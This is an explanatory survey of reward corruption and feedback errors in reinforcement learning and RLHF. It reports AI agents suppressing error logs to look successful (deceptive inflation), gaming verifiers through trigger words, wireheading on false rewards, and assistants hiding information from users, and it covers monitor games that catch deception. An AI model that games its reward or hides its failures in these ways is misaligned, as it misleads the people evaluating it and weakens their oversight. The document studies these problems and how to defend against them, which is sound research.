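In a house where the robot can go to any of six rooms in one step, this comes to 31,104 steps. The figure is only used to prove that the time is finite. A robot that stayed in each room until it had heard about all six would need roughly 88 steps on average.

The two conditions are sufficient but not necessary. Everitt and colleagues mention that the agent could also identify corrupt states one at a time and then ignore them. If the agent has already identified both corrupt rooms from votes about other rooms, a single report from any remaining room is enough.

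### From learning the reward to low regret

A second theorem concerns the CR agent, which maximises expected true reward. Under the same conditions, its average regret per step goes to 0 in the long run. With ordinary feedback, this average could stay close to 1.

The proof compares the CR agent with a simpler policy, which explores at random until it knows all the true rewards and then runs UCRL2, a standard learning algorithm for MDPs with accurate rewards. Exploration adds a fixed expected amount of regret. After that, total regret over t steps grows no faster than roughly √t, ignoring a logarithm, so quadrupling the length of the run halves the bound on regret per step. If the CR agent's total regret in some world grew in proportion to t, its expected regret over all worlds would eventually exceed that of the simpler policy, because the agent gives every world a positive prior probability.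 This is impossible because the CR agent maximises expected true reward, which is the same as minimising expected regret.

The result also shows that the agent does not need instructions to collect votes, because cross-checking is already the best strategy by the agent's own standard. But the theorem does not limit how long regret takes to fall, and it may stay high for a long time if the agent initially considers the actual world very unlikely. The theorem also does not cover the RL agent, which would still go to the shower to get the reading of 1.

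### Four ways to learn about reward

Everitt and colleagues apply the theorem to four methods. Ordinary reinforcement learning fails because it observes each reward from only one state. One is more than 2q only if q = 0, so the method is safe only when there is no corruption.

A CIRL agent learns from a supervisor's actions. If the supervisor goes left instead of right, the states to the left must be worth at least as much as those to the right. These actions give the agent information about other states, but mostly ones within a few steps of the supervisor. If the shower has one door, the robot can perhaps learn about it only from the supervisor's behaviour in the bathroom and the adjoining hallway. With q = 2, the robot would need five such places.

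An agent could also learn values from stories, such as news reports, novels and films, which describe how people judge events. It can hear a story about showers in almost any room, so it can observe each state from many places. In the version of semi-supervised reinforcement learning that Everitt and colleagues consider, a person occasionally gives the agent a careful evaluation of some situation. The agent can receive an evaluation of a shower while it is in the safe laboratory.

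| Method | From where can the agent observe the reward of a state? | Does it meet the condition? |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | Only that state | Only without corruption |
| CIRL | Mostly nearby states | Often not |
| Learning from stories | Almost anywhere | Plausibly, by majority vote |
| Semi-supervised reinforcement learning | A safe state | Plausibly, from the safe state |

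These verdicts are informal estimates of how observation graphs would look in practice, not theorems. Learning from stories can also fail. For example, Everitt and colleagues imagine an agent that finds a state where its story channel carries only stories about its own greatness. The agent is protected because it can hear other stories elsewhere. Everitt and colleagues recommend combining methods, as people do when they learn from pleasure and pain, from watching others, from stories and from their parents' judgements. Later work on decoupled approval applied the idea of decoupled feedback to actions instead of states.

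### Can a CIRL agent wirehead?

Before the theorem, researchers had disagreed about whether a CIRL agent is vulnerable. Some argued that it is not, because it uses its observations only as evidence about the reward and has no incentive to falsify them. Others replied that the agent observes only the human behaviour that results from the reward function, and that a false observation of behaviour can mislead it just as a false reward can.

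Everitt and colleagues support the second group with a counterexample. In terms of the house, the robot can go to the kitchen, go to the shower, or wait and let its owner influence where it goes next. The owner can signal "kitchen" or "shower". When the robot waits in the shower, it always sees the signal for the shower but ends up in the kitchen half the time. The robot considers two explanations for this.

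| | Hypothesis 1 | Hypothesis 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Owner prefers | Kitchen | Shower |
| Signal the owner gives in the shower | Kitchen | Shower |
| Signal the robot sees | Shower | Shower |
| Are observations in the shower corrupt? | Yes | No |
| Why the robot ends up in the kitchen half the time | The kitchen signal works only half the time | The shower signal works only half the time |

Both hypotheses predict the same observations. The kitchen is not corrupt, but the owner's actions there don't affect whether the robot goes to the shower, so the robot can't learn from them which room the owner prefers. All its evidence about that preference comes from the corrupt room. If the robot starts with a probability of 0.9 that its observations are sound, it keeps that probability however long it watches. It concludes that its owner wants it in the shower and stays there. If the first hypothesis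 is true, its regret is as high as possible.

One objection to the example was that the robot has more options than its owner, since the robot can go straight to the shower but the owner cannot send it there from the kitchen. The critic argued that if the two had the same actions, the robot's beliefs about the shower would not matter. Everitt replied that the robot could end up in the shower by chance, so it only has to be able to stay there, and the owner's actions in the kitchen must provide no information about the shower. This answers most of the objection, because even a robot restricted to its owner's two actions would choose the one it thinks it saw, which is the more likely of the two to keep it in the shower.

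Another critic disliked the example's reliance on a misperceived action. The agent will learn the right values if the human acts exactly according to their preferences and the agent observes this correctly. The critic would have preferred to break the first condition, for example by having a simple automated system act in the human's place in one state, which is an easy programming mistake to make. Everitt replied that misperception is plausible, because small changes to an image can make a neural network misclassify it. He agreed that irrational behaviour, such as that of a person under the influence of drugs or propaganda, could be modelled in much the same way. He had chosen a sensory error because the example then works even with a perfectly rational human.

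Part of the disagreement is about the word "wirehead". Everitt used it for any agent in a state where the observed reward differs from the true reward, which includes the CIRL robot. The narrower definition requires the agent to take control of its reward channel. It excludes the robot, which is only mistaken about what its owner wants and would leave the shower if it learned the truth. The first group was right that the robot has no motive to take control of its reward channel, but the second was right that this does not prevent the loss. The CIRL example also needs a more elaborate coincidence than a wet reward sensor does, and Everitt and colleagues accept that CIRL agents may be less vulnerable than ordinary reinforcement learners for this reason.

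### False agreement and false locations

Everitt noted that the robot gains only some protection by waiting for several states to confirm an estimate before trusting it, because a cluster of corrupt states that agree with one another can recreate the counterexample.

The theorem holds even if corrupt states agree, provided that q counts all of them, but q is hard to know. Suppose each room has a 20 percent chance of giving a false report about the shower, and that all false reports say 1. If the faults are independent, a majority of five rooms is wrong about 6 percent of the time, and a majority of fifteen about 0.4 percent. But if the faults all come from one leaking pipe that wets the sensor in every room, the majority is wrong 20 percent of the time however many rooms the robot consults, and designers who treat the faults as independent will set q too low.

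The vote also fails if the owner's judgement is wrong. Suppose the owner wrongly believes that a cleaning fluid is harmless. The owner will praise a floor cleaned with it whether the robot asks in the kitchen, the hallway or the laboratory. This error depends on s′, the state under evaluation, so the robot gets the same wrong answer from every vantage point, including the "safe" state. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that irrational humans and mistaken evaluations probably need different assumptions.

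Finally, the robot needs to know where it is. It trusts reports from the laboratory because the laboratory is safe. If a fault makes its camera show the laboratory while it is in the shower, it will treat the shower's false reports as safe. One such report is enough to mislead it, because a single safe report is decisive under the first condition of the theorem.

Later work studied mistaken judgement and hidden states as problems for the supervisor. In these models, the AI system may know the exact state of the world while the person evaluating the system does not.

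### When the evaluator sees only part of the outcome

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses people's choices between pairs of outputs to train a model to produce outputs they would prefer. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses what happens if people see only part of what the system did. In its main example, an AI agent installs CUDA, software for running programs on Nvidia's graphics chips. The human evaluator sees only the log, and the agent can suppress error messages so that a failed installation leaves nothing in the log.

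Let G(s) be the true return of a sequence of events s, and let o be what the human sees of it. The human has a belief B(s | o) about what happened and judges o by the return expected under this belief. If o is fixed by s, RLHF learns

G_obs(s) = Σ over s′ of B(s′ | o) · G(s′)

G_obs is how good the events look, whereas G is how good they are. With enough data, training favours the policy with the highest expected G_obs. Lang and colleagues assume that the human is otherwise consistent, choosing the better-looking option more often as the difference in how good the options look grows. They call this assumption optimistic, since real people make other mistakes.

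To see how the incentive arises, suppose the installation succeeds half the time, and that success is worth 2, a failure with a visible error −1, a hidden failure −2, and not trying 0. When the log is empty, the human assigns probability p to the agent having hidden a failure and 1 − p to it not having tried, so the human's expected value for an empty log is −2p.

| Strategy | True value | Apparent value if p = 0.1 | Apparent value if p = 0.6 |
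|---|---|---|---|
| Install with normal logging | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Install and hide errors | 0 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| Do not install | 0 | −0.2 | −1.2 |

A trusting human, with p = 0.1, trains the agent to hide errors. When p rises above 0.5, the agent switches to normal logging. Lang and colleagues calculated such thresholds for their own version of the example and found that a simulated learner switched exactly where they predicted.

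Too much suspicion can also cause problems. In another example, the agent installs NumPy, a software library, and a successful installation normally leaves the log empty. If the human suspects that an empty log means the agent didn't try, the agent learns to produce a long log that the human would rather not read. Lang and colleagues call this overjustification, and they call hiding errors deceptive inflation.

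They prove that at least one of the two must occur whenever partial observation leads RLHF to a worse policy. Let J be the true value of a policy and J_obs its apparent value. Let E⁺ be the average amount by which the human overestimates the return and E⁻ the average amount by which they underestimate it. Then

J_obs = J + E⁺ − E⁻

The policy that RLHF selects has a higher J_obs and a lower J than the truly best policy, so its E⁺ − E⁻ must be higher. Either its E⁺ is higher, which together with the higher J_obs meets the paper's definition of deceptive inflation, or its E⁻ is lower, which together with the lower J meets the definition of overjustification. The definitions do not mention intent, so an agent that has merely learned that empty logs earn approval still counts as deceptively inflating its performance.

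### Modelling what the evaluator believes

If the designers knew the human's beliefs, they could interpret the feedback more accurately, just as an agent that knew the corruption function could correct a false reading. Lang and colleagues tested this in four settings with a simulated human. Standard RLHF never found the best policy, while a version that modelled the human's beliefs found it in three settings. They attributed one of those three successes to luck, because the feedback in that setting did not fully determine the return.

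The remaining failure is like that of the CR agent in the six-room house. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent suppressed errors. Suppose the human sees this log, considers the two cases equally likely and gives feedback that implies a value of 2. This feedback fits a return of 2 in both cases, but it also fits a return of 0 for normal logging and 4 for suppressed errors. A learner that adopts the second interpretation will hide errors, even though its model of the human is correct. In general, feedback determines the return only up to such differences, which Lang and colleagues call the ambiguity. In some environments, including the NumPy example, the ambiguity is zero, and small errors in the model of the human's beliefs then cause only small errors in the inferred return.

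They also suggest combining many easy evaluations based on partial information with a few laborious ones based on everything that happened. The laborious evaluations would have the same function as the laboratory in the 2017 theorem.

Nobody can write down what a person believes about every possible sequence of events in a complex environment. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) therefore describes beliefs using a limited set of features, such as whether a robot hand has grasped a ball. In an early RLHF experiment, evaluators watching a video sometimes approved because the hand appeared to hold the ball when the hand was only in front of it. If the designers know that the evaluator believed the ball was in the hand, they can credit the approval to grasping rather than to what the robot did.

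This model also covers evaluators who see everything but misjudge it, such as someone who reads a complete mathematical proof but cannot tell whether it is correct. The ambiguity disappears if the evaluator's beliefs across all observations vary enough to cover every combination of features that can occur. Lang and Forré show that a more general model of the evaluator can replace an exact one if it can represent everything the exact one can and leaves no ambiguity of its own. They suggest building such a model from the internal representations of a large AI model, but have not tested this.

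### Errors that more votes do not correct

*Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (2024) treats an annotator's bias as a fixed perturbation of each comparison. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, instead attributes errors to limited attention. People can be evenly divided between two answers because the answers are about equally good, or because one is much better in a way that is hard to notice. Standard reward models treat both cases as a small difference in quality. In Xing's model, the log-odds that a person chooses the first answer are

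η + β · Δ

where Δ is the real difference in quality, β is the attention the person gives to it, and η is any habitual preference, for example for a familiar format.

If β varies between comparisons, a reward model can learn the wrong ranking even though most people choose the better answer every time. Suppose A is worth 2, B is worth 1 and C is worth 0. Let β be 0.1 for A against B, 0.05 for A against C and 0.5 for B against C, because C's faults are obvious only next to B. With η = 0, 52.5 percent of people prefer A to B, 52.5 percent prefer A to C and 62.2 percent prefer B to C. A standard reward model fitted to equal numbers of these comparisons ranks answers by their total share of the votes. That total is 1.05 for A and 1.10 for B, so the model ranks B first.

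More data would only make the model more certain of this ranking. When attention is low but votes still favor the better answer on average, more votes can help. Finding out which of two answers is better takes a number of votes proportional to 1/(β²Δ²), so halving attention quadruples the number needed. Xing also examined votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two language models, and found more circular preferences than chance would produce. No single score per model can represent circular preferences. Uneven attention would cause them, but so could real differences in taste.

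### A monitor with a full view

*Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes another approach, a game in which a second AI system, the monitor, reads everything the agent did and reports any deception. A verifier then checks the report. The monitor gains c points for a correct accusation, gets 0 for correctly finding no deception, and loses c points for a wrong report. The agent receives its usual reward minus λ times the monitor's score, where λ sets the size of the penalty.

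With a perfect verifier, the agent stops deceiving if the expected penalty for each deceptive policy is greater than the extra evaluation error it exploits. In the installation example with p = 0.1, hiding errors inflates the apparent value by 0.9. Hidden failures occur in half of all runs, so if the monitor catches every one and a verified accusation scores 1, the expected penalty is 0.5λ, which exceeds 0.9 when λ is above 1.8. The guarantee also holds for an imperfect verifier, under a modified condition on the penalty, if the verifier's expected score is always off by less than c/2, because correct reports then still score higher than incorrect ones.

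Like the majority vote, this works only if errors stay below a known limit. The designers need some reason to believe the verifier is accurate enough specifically when the agent is trying to mislead it. Li and colleagues trained small language models (4 to 8 billion parameters) on three kinds of task. Their method reduced deception by 26 percent more than the best alternative in a role-playing test, and the benefit persisted when a weaker model monitored a stronger one.

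### Assistants that hide information from people they want to help

In RLHF, the agent hides errors because it is trained to please the evaluator. In *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2024) asked whether an assistant that completely shared a person's goal would ever restrict what that person sees. They extended CIRL to a world that the human and the assistant each see only in part.

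Often the assistant would not interfere with what the human sees. In one example, the assistant tries to install CUDA, with a 50 percent chance of success, and the human then decides whether to run an experiment. The experiment is worth 1 if the installation worked and −2 if it failed. Without a log, running it has an expected value of −0.5, so the human does nothing and gets 0. With a log, the human runs it only after a success, for an expected value of 0.5. The assistant therefore turns logging on, even though this reveals its own errors. Emmons and colleagues prove that an assistant with no private information never needs to interfere with what the human sees if the human acts optimally.

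The answer changes when the assistant knows something that it cannot say. Suppose the human asks for a list of available CUDA versions, and only the assistant knows which ones are compatible with the rest of the system. Its best action is to remove the incompatible versions from the list. By itself, this action deletes information. But if the human knows that the assistant always removes exactly the incompatible versions, the shorter list gives the human more useful information than the full one. Emmons and colleagues prove that there is always an optimal pair of strategies that avoids interference when interference is judged by the assistant's whole policy rather than by a single action. The result assumes that the human responds optimally to the policy. If the assistant can tell the human which versions work, it doesn't need to edit the list.

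People who don't respond in this way give the assistant other reasons to interfere. Suppose an assistant needs to learn whether its user prefers machines optimised for graphics chips or for ordinary processors, but the user has only two ordinary machines to choose from. If the assistant makes one of them look like a graphics machine, it can learn the preference from the user's choice and use it in many later decisions. An optimal user could communicate the preference through a prearranged code, but Emmons and colleagues consider that implausible. Neither the interference nor the code is needed if the user has a channel for stating preferences.

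A user's tendency to make mistakes can also make it better to give them less information. Suppose a user has to choose between two command options. The worse one is worth 0, and the better one is equally likely to be worth 1 or 7. The full manual gives the exact values, while a short summary shows only which option is better, so the user values the better option at its average of 4. The user picks the better option with probability 1/(1 + e^(−d)), where d is the difference in value that they perceive. With the summary, d is always 4 and the expected value of the user's choice is 3.93. With the manual, the user makes more mistakes when the difference is only 1, and the expected value falls to 3.86, so the assistant should show the summary.

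Interference can also prevent the human from using information that the assistant lacks. Emmons and colleagues simulated a choice between products in which the human knew one attribute of each product and the assistant knew another attribute of some of them. The assistant could steer the human by hiding products, but hiding a product also hid the attribute that only the human could see. The more private information the assistant had, the stronger its incentive to hide products.

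## Limiting optimisation and detecting corrupt states

Decoupled feedback needs a second source of information about reward, and many systems have only the reward signal. Everitt and colleagues point out that an ordinary reinforcement learner is often much easier to build than an agent that learns from a supervisor's actions, from stories or from careful evaluations. Such a learner can still limit its losses if its designers know something about the errors, for example that false readings are rare, stand out from neighbouring ones, add up to a limited total, or occur at a known rate.

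### Choosing at random among high readings

In the six-room house, the RL agent and the CR agent failed because each settled on a room with one particular reading, and in some possible world that reading was false. A robot that chooses at random has no favourite room in which a false reading could catch it every time. Everitt and colleagues adapted this idea from Jessica Taylor, who proposed it in 2016 as a safer alternative to maximising. Their quantilising agent has a threshold δ below 1 and follows three steps:

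1. It walks at random until it has visited every state.
2. It picks a state at random, with equal probabilities, from all those with an observed reward of at least δ.
3. It goes to that state and stays there.

Suppose that there are n states, all of them risky, that at most q are corrupt, and that m states have readings of at least δ. At worst, these m states include all q corrupt ones, each with a true reward of 0. The other m − q readings are accurate, so those states have a true reward of at least δ. The agent's expected true reward per step is therefore at least

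δ · (1 − q/m)

To find m, the proof uses the third part of the easy-environment assumption, that at most a fraction δ of the states have a true reward below δ. At least (1 − δ)n states then reach the threshold. A few of them may have false low readings and drop out, but a corrupt state that hides a good reward cannot also inflate a bad one, so the result still holds. Since no policy can earn more than 1 per step, average regret is at most

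1 − δ · (1 − q/((1 − δ)n))

A higher threshold raises the reward in the sound states but leaves fewer of them, so the agent is more likely to pick a corrupt one. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best compromise:

δ = 1 − √(q/n), with regret of at most 1 − (1 − √(q/n))²

If 0.1 percent of states are corrupt, the best threshold is 1 − √0.001, or about 0.968. In a house of 1,000 rooms with one false reading, at least 32 rooms meet this threshold. The robot loses up to 0.032 per step by accepting rooms slightly below 1, and about 0.031 through its chance of picking the room with the false reading, or about 0.06 in total. With two false readings the bound is 0.087, whereas the RL and CR agents could lose 0.999 per step in a house of that size.

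The method needs many good states for each corrupt one. In the six-room house, with two false readings, the bound on the robot's loss is 0.82 per step, only slightly below the 0.83 that the other agents lose. The robot does better than its bound in world K, where rooms 1 and 6 have false readings. Its threshold is 0.42, so it picks among rooms 3 to 6, whose true rewards average 0.54, and loses 0.46 per step. In world H, where every reading is accurate, it loses 0.25 per step by picking among the same rooms, while the RL agent loses nothing.

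Random choice helps because corrupt states tend to be the ones that a maximiser chooses. It would achieve nothing if false readings fell at random among the states. Everitt and colleagues compare it to shuffling each list before running a sorting program that is fast on most lists but slow on a few. The shuffling protects against anyone who deliberately supplies the slow lists.

They also speculate about their earlier examples. In the boat race, circling scored only about 20 percent more than winning strategies, so an agent that gave up 20 percent of its score could choose among many ways of winning. But a hijacked reward channel may give far higher readings than anything else. If ordinary rooms read at most 0.3 and hijacked states read 1, any threshold above 0.3 leaves only hijacked states to choose from. Everitt and colleagues expect hijacking to require rare and deliberate sequences of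 actions. If so, a low threshold would still give the agent a good chance of avoiding it.

### Why ordinary exploration gives no such protection

Many learning algorithms already act at random some of the time. An ε-greedy learner takes a random action in a small fraction ε of steps and otherwise takes the action with the highest estimated value. A softmax learner may take any action, but is more likely to take those with higher estimated values. Everitt and colleagues show with a simple example that neither method protects against corruption.

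Suppose the robot in the house can choose among ten doors at every step. One leads to the kitchen, where the reading of 0.9 is accurate. The other nine lead to the shower, where the reading is 1 but the true reward is 0. An ε-greedy robot that acts at random in 10 percent of steps enters the kitchen in only 1 percent of steps, so its average true reward is 0.009 per step. A softmax robot takes the kitchen door at most one time in ten, because that door has the lowest estimated value, so its average is at most 0.09. A quantilising robot with a threshold of 0.5 chooses between the two rooms with equal probability, instead of among the ten doors, so its expected true reward is 0.45.

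### The gridworld experiment

Everitt and colleagues then compared the agents on a grid of 25 tiles. The grid had one, two or four goal tiles, each with a true reward of 0.9, and one corrupt tile with an observed reward of 1 and a true reward of 0. Empty tiles gave 0.1, and walking into a wall gave 0. The agent could move in four directions or stay put. Each agent had 100 runs of a million steps. The table lists average observed reward, then average true reward, and includes the standard deviation of true reward for the quantilising agents.

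| Agent | One goal tile | Two goal tiles | Four goal tiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning, ε = 0.1 | 0.92 / 0.01 | 0.92 / 0.03 | 0.92 / 0.01 |
| Softmax Q-learning | 0.67 / 0.03 | 0.67 / 0.07 | 0.66 / 0.11 |
| Quantilising, δ = 0.2 | 0.84 / 0.38 ± 0.35 | 0.93 / 0.59 ± 0.43 | 0.92 / 0.74 ± 0.35 |
| Quantilising, δ = 0.5 | 0.94 / 0.13 ± 0.27 | 0.93 / 0.62 ± 0.42 | 0.93 / 0.67 ± 0.39 |
| Quantilising, δ = 0.8 | 0.98 / 0.05 ± 0.18 | 0.94 / 0.50 ± 0.45 | 0.92 / 0.77 ± 0.32 |

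With two or four goal tiles, the quantilising agents observed about as much reward as Q-learning but earned far more true reward. Each agent chooses a tile once and stays there, never finding out if it is corrupt. The standard deviations are large because in most runs the agent earns either about 0.9 true reward per step or almost none.

The grid violates the third part of the easy-environment assumption, which allows at most 20 percent of tiles to have a true reward below 0.2. In the grid, between 84 and 96 percent do. Under the assumption, a threshold of 0.8 would limit regret to 0.36 per step. With one goal tile, an agent that picks evenly between the goal and the corrupt tile has a regret of 0.45 per step.

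The measured results with one goal tile are worse than this. All three thresholds lie between 0.1 and 0.9, so they allow the same tiles, and the choice of threshold should make no difference. An agent that picked evenly among them would earn 0.45 with one goal, 0.60 with two and 0.72 with four. The results for two and four goals are close to these values, but with one goal the agents earned 0.38, 0.13 and 0.05. Everitt and colleagues don't explain why. The agent in the experiment seems not to have picked evenly, so the one-goal results are weak evidence about quantilisation as they define it.

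### When the agent cannot stay put

In most environments an agent cannot collect high reward by staying in one state. It could instead choose at random among policies with high observed reward, but many of those policies may be different routes to the same corrupt state. Everitt and colleagues therefore require that the policies it chooses from get their reward from different states.

A state's contribution to a policy is the fraction of time the policy spends there multiplied by the observed reward. A set of k states supports the policy at level δ if each of them contributes at least δ/k. Suppose a robot walks in a loop through the kitchen, the hallway, the bedroom and the landing, spending a quarter of its time in each. The observed reward is 1 in the kitchen and bedroom and 0 in the other two rooms. The kitchen and bedroom each contribute 1/4, so together they support this policy at level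 1/2.

The general agent first estimates these contributions for every fixed policy. It then finds non-overlapping supporting sets that cover as many states as possible, picks a covered state at random, and follows the policy that state's set supports. The agent is more likely to choose a policy with a larger supporting set, which is desirable because a policy that collects reward in many states is less exposed to a single false reading. Regret is again at most 1 − δ(1 − q/m), where m is now the number of covered states.

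This bound is usually weak because travelling takes time. If a robot must spend nine steps out of ten in rooms where the observed reward is 0, no policy has support above level 0.1, so the bound cannot fall below 0.9. The agent's real loss may be much smaller, because the bound measures loss against a reward of 1 at every step, which no policy could earn in such a house.

The computation is also impractical. With five actions and 25 tiles, there are 5²⁵, or about 3 × 10¹⁷, fixed policies, and the agent would have to follow each one long enough to measure it. Everitt and colleagues present the definition only as theory and leave a practical version to later work.

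### Spiky corruption

A quantilising agent never learns which readings are false. Mancuso and colleagues try to identify them, using their assumption that true reward changes only gradually from one state to the next. The designers supply a distance d(x, y) between any two states, on the same scale as the rewards. A corrupt reward MDP counts as spiky if it meets three conditions:

- At least one state is not corrupt.
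- True rewards are smooth: |Ṙ(x) − Ṙ(y)| ≤ d(x, y) for every pair of states.
- Every corrupt state violates this limit more, compared with the non-corrupt states, than any non-corrupt state does compared with all states.

One way to measure violation is to count the states whose readings differ from x's by more than the distance allows. Another is to add up the excess. The example below uses the count for five rooms in a row, with neighbours 0.1 apart. Room 4 is the shower.

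| Room | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 1 | 0.3 |
| Violations | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 1 |

The detection algorithm sorts the states by their violations, highest first. It takes each state in turn, compares it only with states it has not yet marked as corrupt, and marks it if any violation remains. It stops at the first state with none. Here it marks room 4, whose reading conflicts with every other room's. The next room then has no violations left, so the algorithm stops. Mancuso and colleagues prove that the algorithm finds exactly the corrupt states whenever the three conditions hold.

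The distances also limit the true reward in room 4. Room 3 has a reward of 0.3 and is 0.1 away, so the shower's true reward must be between 0.2 and 0.4. In general, the true reward in a corrupt state x has a lower limit l(x), which is the highest value of Ṙ(y) − d(x, y) over the non-corrupt states y. Its upper limit u(x) is the lowest value of Ṙ(y) + d(x, y) over the same states. In a non-corrupt state, both limits equal the true reward.

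The regret bound follows from these limits. If the agent plans as though every state's true reward equalled its upper limit u(x), the best possible true return is at most the return the agent expects. The agent's true return is at least the sum of the lower limits l(x) along its path. Its regret is therefore at most the expected sum of u(x) − l(x) over the states it visits. Each step in the shower adds at most 0.2 to this sum, and steps in the other rooms add nothing.

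Mancuso and colleagues concede that in some environments this bound is as large as the whole range of possible returns. They suggest using it to decide which state to ask a supervisor about when the number of questions must be kept low. But if some optimal policy avoids every corrupt state, an agent that plans with the lower limits has no regret, because its estimates are exact along that policy and never too high elsewhere.

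An online version of the detection algorithm looks for spikes within each run and trains the agent on lower limits for the true rewards. It needs a stronger assumption, that corrupt states stand out within every possible run. In the first test environment, a grid of 25 tiles, rewards rose from 6 near the start to 10 at the goal, but two corners showed a reward of 11 when their true reward was 6. PPO, a standard learning algorithm, went to one of these corners and got an observed return of 73 but a true return of 48. With the detection algorithm, it reached 64, the same as an agent that saw the true rewards, but took 57,000 episodes instead of about 31,000.

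A second grid had two more false tiles on the direct route, so the best policy had to cross one. Mancuso and colleagues report a true return of 64 here too, after about twice as many episodes as with true rewards. That return does not fit their diagram, where no eight-step route earns more than 62. The diagram also puts a true reward of 6 next to one of 9, which breaks the smoothness condition at the distances they used. The first grid is therefore the better evidence, and they built it to satisfy the theorem.

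Smooth corruption would defeat the algorithm. Suppose damp affects the sensor a little in room 2, more in room 3 and most in the shower, so the five rooms read 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.7. No pair of readings breaks the limit, so the algorithm stops after checking the first state and marks nothing as corrupt, and the robot settles in the shower. A large block of false readings can do more damage. If rooms 3, 4 and 5 all read 1, each of them conflicts only with rooms 1 and 2, while rooms 1 and 2 each conflict with three others. The algorithm then marks the two sound rooms as corrupt. The third condition excludes this case, but the robot cannot tell from its readings whether that condition holds.

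Detecting spiky corruption requires knowing how quickly the true reward can change, rather than knowing the true reward itself. Someone has to supply this knowledge as a distance between states. If the distance is too large, the algorithm misses false readings, and if it is too small, the algorithm marks real differences in reward as errors. Mancuso and colleagues list learning the distance from data as a priority for future work.

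### A budget for corruption

Research on corruption-robust reinforcement learning usually assumes an adversary with a fixed budget C, and the size of each change to a reward counts against it. The adversary may choose which rewards to change and by how much, and the changes don't have to look unusual. The regret bound of Wei, Dann and Zimmert depends on C.

A budget C that limits the total error makes repeated readings useful again. If C is 50 and the shower's true reward is 0, the adversary can raise the reading to 1 only 50 times, so after 1,000 visits the average reading is at most 0.05. The designers don't need to know which states are corrupt or how reward varies between rooms, because the budget ensures that accurate readings eventually outweigh false ones.

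No algorithm can avoid losing reward to corruption. Suppose the true reward is either 1 in the kitchen and 0 in the shower, or the reverse, and the adversary makes the observed reward 0.5 in both rooms. Each false reading uses 0.5 of the budget C, so the adversary can continue for 2C steps. The robot learns nothing about which room is better during those steps, and its losses in the two possible worlds add up to 1 per step, or 2C in total. It therefore loses at least C in one of the two worlds.

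This assumption suits an attacker who uses up resources or risks discovery with each interference, but not the shower, where the short circuit recurs on every visit.

### Known error rates in automatic verifiers

A learner can average out errors if they are random. Romoff, Henderson and colleagues (2018), in *Reward Estimation for Variance Reduction in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a separate estimator of the reward and used its output in place of each noisy reading. On four simulated robot tasks with heavy random noise, the method improved on the best alternative by 176 percent on average, but without noise it did about 8 percent worse.

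Averaging cannot remove a bias, but designers can correct for one if they know how often errors occur. This approach has become important in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which trains language models with automatic verifiers. A verifier compares the model's answer with a known solution, or runs its code against tests, and returns 1 or 0. In *Checking the Checkers*, Gupta and Joshi (2026) surveyed 58 studies of verifier errors. On one set of 500 mathematics problems, a language-model verifier accepted 33.6 percent of wrong answers and rejected 16.2 percent of correct ones. A rule-based verifier accepted no wrong answers but rejected 10.4 percent of correct ones.

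Let ρ⁺ be the probability that the verifier accepts a wrong answer and ρ⁻ the probability that it rejects a correct one. If these probabilities depend on nothing except whether the answer is correct, the expected observed reward is

ρ⁺ + J · ṙ, where J = 1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻

and ṙ is the true reward, 1 or 0. *Reinforcement Learning with Perturbed Rewards* (2018) shows how to undo this distortion when the rates are known. Replace an observed 1 by (1 − ρ⁺)/J and an observed 0 by −ρ⁺/J. With ρ⁺ = 0.3 and ρ⁻ = 0.2, J is 0.5, so acceptance counts as 1.4 and rejection as −0.6. A correct answer then receives 0.8 × 1.4 − 0.2 × 0.6 = 1 on average, and a wrong one receives 0.3 × 1.4 − 0.7 × 0.6 = 0. The corrected reward equals the true reward on average, though it becomes noisier as J approaches 0.

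GRPO, a common training method, compares each answer's score with the average score for a group of answers to the same question. This removes the constant ρ⁺, so errors of this type mainly slow learning by the factor J. If J is 0, the model learns nothing, and if J is negative, it learns to give wrong answers. In one study in Gupta and Joshi's survey, researchers flipped the rewards for 40 percent of questions, and a model with 7 billion parameters improved from 4.8 to 72.0 percent correct. It reached 75.9 percent without noise. Another model collapsed at 30 percent noise, so the theory does not predict every case.

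Designers also have to estimate the verifier's error rates. Gupta and Joshi describe a method that needs only ρ⁻ and estimates it during training by sending about a tenth of rejected answers to a second verifier. When a checker rejected correct answers because of their format, this method raised the final score from 20.4 to 31.2. Rates from one verifier may not apply to another. *Where the Verifier Fails* (2026) tests verifiers on rewritten forms of the reference answer that are mathematically identical to it, so every rejection is an error. Four configurations of widely used software accepted from 53.8 to 95.2 percent of these forms.

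### Errors that the model can learn to trigger

Known rates stop being useful when the model can influence them. Suppose that a verifier accepts every wrong answer that contains a certain word, and that 1 percent of the model's wrong answers contain it at the start. Then ρ⁺ is 0.01, and if the verifier never rejects a correct answer, J is 0.99. The correction gives each accepted answer a reward of 0.99/0.99 = 1, the same as without the correction. Training reinforces the word until every wrong answer contains it, which raises ρ⁺ to 1. The rate the designers measured was correct at the start but no longer applies.

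*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) reports experiments of this kind on simple arithmetic tasks. When the verifier accepted wrong answers containing the word "python", final accuracy was 0.6 percent, compared with 85.6 percent under an accurate verifier. When it accepted wrong answers that opened with "Certainly", accuracy stalled at 64.3 percent. A trigger that worked only half the time did not cause this kind of damage, because the model gained too little from using it. Neither the overall error rate nor J predicts which of these outcomes to expect. Gupta and Joshi say that nobody has yet tested the corrections based on error rates against errors that a model can learn to trigger.

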